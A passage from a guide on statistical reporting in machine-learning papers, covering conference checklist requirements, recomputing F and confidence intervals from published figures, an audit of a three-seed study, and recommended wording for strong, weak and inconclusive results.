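Machine-learning conferences require few of these details. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest, rejects papers without a completed checklist, which includes a question about error bars and statistical significance. But authors may answer "no" with a short reason, such as the compute needed for error bars, and that is generally not grounds for rejection.

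The American Psychological Association's *Journal Article Reporting Standards* (2020) go much further. They are recommendations for studies of people and animals, but most apply to training runs if you replace "participant" with "run".

| Information | NeurIPS checklist, 2026 | APA standards, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of observations | Mentioned only as a possible limitation | Planned and achieved numbers |
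| Spread | Error bars, with their definition and source of variation | Standard deviation of each group |
| Tests | Accepted in place of error bars | Every test, with exact p, degrees of freedom and mean squares |
| Effect sizes with intervals | Intervals accepted, effect sizes not mentioned | For every test where possible |
| Reason for the sample size | Not mentioned | Yes, including any stopping rule |
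| Planned and unplanned analyses | Not mentioned | Listed separately |
| Failed or excluded runs | Whether they used extra compute | Exclusion rules and missing data |

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is more direct about the number of runs. Its *Reproducibility Checklist* for the 2023 conference asks whether a paper states how many runs each result comes from, gives a measure of variation and uses appropriate statistical tests. The same items appear in a *Reproducibility Checklist* that one team completed in 2025, and AAAI still requires a checklist from all authors for its 2027 conference. The checklist's example of an appropriate test is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, but with five shared seeds that test can't give a two-sided p-value below .0625, so the result can't be significant at .05.

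In its 2026 guidelines, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) asks for the number and range of values tried for each hyperparameter and the rule for choosing the final value. These details help readers spot a baseline that had less tuning. The 2026 review form for AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, classes empirical gains without baselines or statistical rigour as only "somewhat significant".

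Some researchers think the requirements have already grown too much. Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, recalls that the 2021 NeurIPS checklist had only one line on statistics, which asked about error bars. Recht finds that question reasonable, because it is useful to know whether a result is stable, but criticises the "statistics creep" that began in 2023. At least one current requirement is worth keeping, though. Authors must state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and confusing the two in the running example would multiply F by five.

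### Recomputing F from means and standard deviations

Many papers publish only a mean and a ± value for each variant. If the ± values are standard deviations and every variant has the same number of runs, that is enough to recompute F:

1. Square the standard deviations and average them. Here each is 4.47, so the mean square within variants is 20.
2. Calculate the variance of the means, dividing by k − 1. The means 66, 70 and 74 have a variance of (16 + 0 + 16)/2 = 16.
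3. Multiply that by the number of runs per variant, which gives 5 × 16 = 80, the mean square between variants.
4. Divide the second mean square by the first: F = 80/20 = 4.00.

Rounding limits how exactly a reviewer can recompute F from the printed means. If the paper had rounded the means to whole numbers, the true F could be anywhere from about 3.1 to 5.1, and p from .084 to .025. A reviewer should work out this range before concluding that a printed F is wrong.

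A mismatch too large to be explained by rounding often comes from misreading the ± value. The table shows what happens if a reader treats each of four quantities, all describing the same fifteen scores, as the usual standard deviation.

| What the ± value really is | Value | F if read as a standard deviation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, dividing by n − 1 | 4.47 | 4.00 | .047 |
| Standard deviation, dividing by n | 4.00 | 5.00 | .026 |
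| Standard error of the mean | 2.00 | 20.0 | .0002 |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 5.55 | 2.6 | .12 |

The second row is easy to produce by accident because NumPy, a widely used Python library, divides by n by default, while another, pandas, divides by n − 1. Dividing by n makes the estimate of run-to-run spread too small, as in the bootstrap. Multiplying the standard deviation by √(n/(n − 1)) corrects this, and the factor is 1.12 for five runs and 1.22 for three. Hashemi and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by stating that they divide by n − 1 and that, with three seeds, the choice changes the standard deviation by a factor of 1.22.

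If the paper also reports F, the ratio of the recomputed F to the reported one suggests why they differ. A ratio of n suggests that the paper reports standard errors, and a ratio of n/(n − 1) suggests that it reports standard deviations computed by dividing by n instead of n − 1.

### Intervals built with 1.96

A 95% interval for a mean is often calculated as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With few runs, the multiplier should be the larger t value introduced earlier (2.78 for five runs, 4.30 for three). For variant A, using 1.96 gives 62.1 to 69.9 instead of 60.4 to 71.6. If scores are normally distributed, an interval calculated with 1.96 contains the true mean about 88% of the time with five runs and 81% with three.

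*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a multiplier of 1.96 for its 95% confidence intervals, with ten runs per setting. These intervals should contain the true mean only about 92% of the time. Multiplying their width by 1.15 would correct them, and the factor would be 1.42 for five runs and 2.20 for three. The intervals closely agree with a percentile bootstrap, but this is little reassurance because the bootstrap is also too narrow with ten runs. The analysis is otherwise careful. It averages over training iterations within each run before comparing settings, and the paper explains how a standard deviation differs from a confidence interval.

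NeurIPS advises authors who haven't verified normality to report a "2-sigma" error bar rather than call it a 96% interval. That label is sensible, but readers may still assume that two standard errors give roughly 95% coverage. With five runs, the coverage is 88% even if the scores are normal.

### Checking the degrees of freedom, p and η²

In a one-way ANOVA, the two degrees of freedom add up to one less than the number of observations. F(2, 12) means 15 observations, which matches three variants with five runs each. With the same design, F(2, 297) probably means that 20 episodes per run were counted as separate observations, which is pseudoreplication. F(2, 11) suggests a missing run, and F(2, 8) may mean that the team treated shared seeds as blocks or used Welch's test.

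Eta-squared should equal F × df₁/(F × df₁ + df₂), where df₁ and df₂ are the two degrees of freedom. In the example that is 8/(8 + 12) = .40. With three variants, p should equal (1 − η²)^((N − 3)/2), as shown earlier, and a reader can solve this for the number of observations:

N = 3 + 2 ln(p)/ln(1 − η²)

Suppose a paper reports η² = .40 and p = .010 for three variants with five runs each. The formula gives N = 21, or seven runs per variant. Either one of the figures is wrong or the analysis used runs that the paper doesn't describe.

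### An audit of a three-seed paper

Bhardwaj, Vock and Steckhan (2026), in *Train, Test, Re-evaluate*, trained systems to find workers' hands in photographs, so that a saw could respond when a hand comes too close. Few available images show gloves, so they used a generative model to add gloves, jewellery or tattoos to real photographs. They compared several training schedules, using the same three seeds for each, and reported a p-value and Cohen's d for each of 16 paired t-tests.

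Here d is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the three per-seed differences, so t = d√3. With 2 degrees of freedom, p = 1 − t/√(t² + 2), taking t as positive. One comparison has d = 5.29, so t = 9.16 and p = .012, which matches the printed value. The other 15 p-values also match, within rounding.

The standard deviations in the results table don't match the reported effect sizes. On photographs of gloved hands, the baseline has a standard deviation of .076 in detection accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two-stage schedule has .011. The standard deviation of the difference can't be more than their sum, .087, but the mean gain of .181 and the d of 1.83 imply .099. Four other comparisons have the same problem. Multiplying the table's standard deviations by 1.22 makes all five possible, so they almost certainly use n as the divisor, while the tests use n − 1. The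 tests are unaffected, but anyone who recomputes F from the table will get a value 1.5 times too large.

Five of the 16 p-values are below .05. After Holm's correction, two remain significant, and both show that training only on edited images is worse than training on real ones. The paper's main result is a gain of 8.7 percentage points for the two-stage schedule on ordinary test images, with p = .071 and an interval from about −2 to 19 points. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this improvement "directional" in the abstract, which is fair, but their conclusion that the edited images have real value in deployment is too strong because the interval includes zero.

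They also recommend reading a d above 0.8 as a large effect even if p is above .05. With three pairs and no true difference, d is above 0.8 in absolute value 30% of the time, so a d that large is weak evidence of a true difference.

Another problem is that the two systems had different amounts of training, which no significance test would reveal. The baseline trained for up to 75 passes over 6,507 images. The two-stage schedule had up to 225 passes over twice as many images, then 20 over the original set, or about six times as much training in total. Some or all of the gain may come from the extra training. A baseline with the same training budget would help to show how much.

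### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can usually answer the first three questions from the paper itself. The others may require asking the team.

1. What counts as one observation, and do the degrees of freedom match the number of runs?
2. Is each ± value a standard deviation, a standard error or an interval, and how did the team calculate it?
3. Do F, p and η² agree with each other and with the table, allowing for rounding?
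4. Which tests did the team plan before seeing the scores, and how many did it run in total?
5. Did it fix the number of runs in advance, and does the paper include every run that started?
6. Did the baseline get as much tuning and training as the new method?
7. Would the abstract still be accurate if the true difference were at the less favourable end of its interval?

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* comes with an add-on for the coding agent Claude Code that checks a draft against the guide's advice. A team could use it before submission but would still need to check the arithmetic.

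### Wording for strong, weak and undecided results

The same guide contrasts two ways of reporting an experiment on SRPT and FIFO, two rules for ordering a computer's jobs. The weak version says only that SRPT improves average waiting time by 60%. The strong version gives the number of seeds (30), the reduction at each end of a range of workloads (63% and 92%) and a condition under which the advantage shrinks. According to the guide, the strong version also commits the writer to a method for confidence intervals, but it gives no interval, so readers can't tell how precise the reductions are.

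The next table gives suggested wording for three results from the running example. The first result involves D, the poor variant added earlier, and its interval is adjusted for comparing all six pairs of variants.

| Result | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Strong: A against D | "A scored 16 points more than D on this benchmark (95% interval 7.9 to 24.1)." |
| Weak: C against A | "C scored 8 points more than A (0.5 to 15.5). The difference is only just significant and depends on assuming equal variances, so it needs a repeat with new seeds." |
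| Undecided: B against A | "B scored 4 points more than A (−3.5 to 11.5). These runs don't show which is better." |

Writing "C outperforms A" would hide how uncertain the second result is, and "B has no effect" would be wrong for the third. A team should say that two variants perform the same only if the interval lies within an equivalence margin it set in advance. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines include a category for negative results, but a p-value above .05 from five seeds is usually inconclusive rather than negative.

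The word "trend" also needs care. Hashemi and colleagues use it for differences that miss their threshold but have the same direction with every seed, and they report the size of the difference relative to the noise. For three shared seeds, a clearer wording is "C scored higher with all three seeds, but two equally good variants would finish in the same order all three times in one experiment out of four", because it lets the reader see how weak the evidence is.
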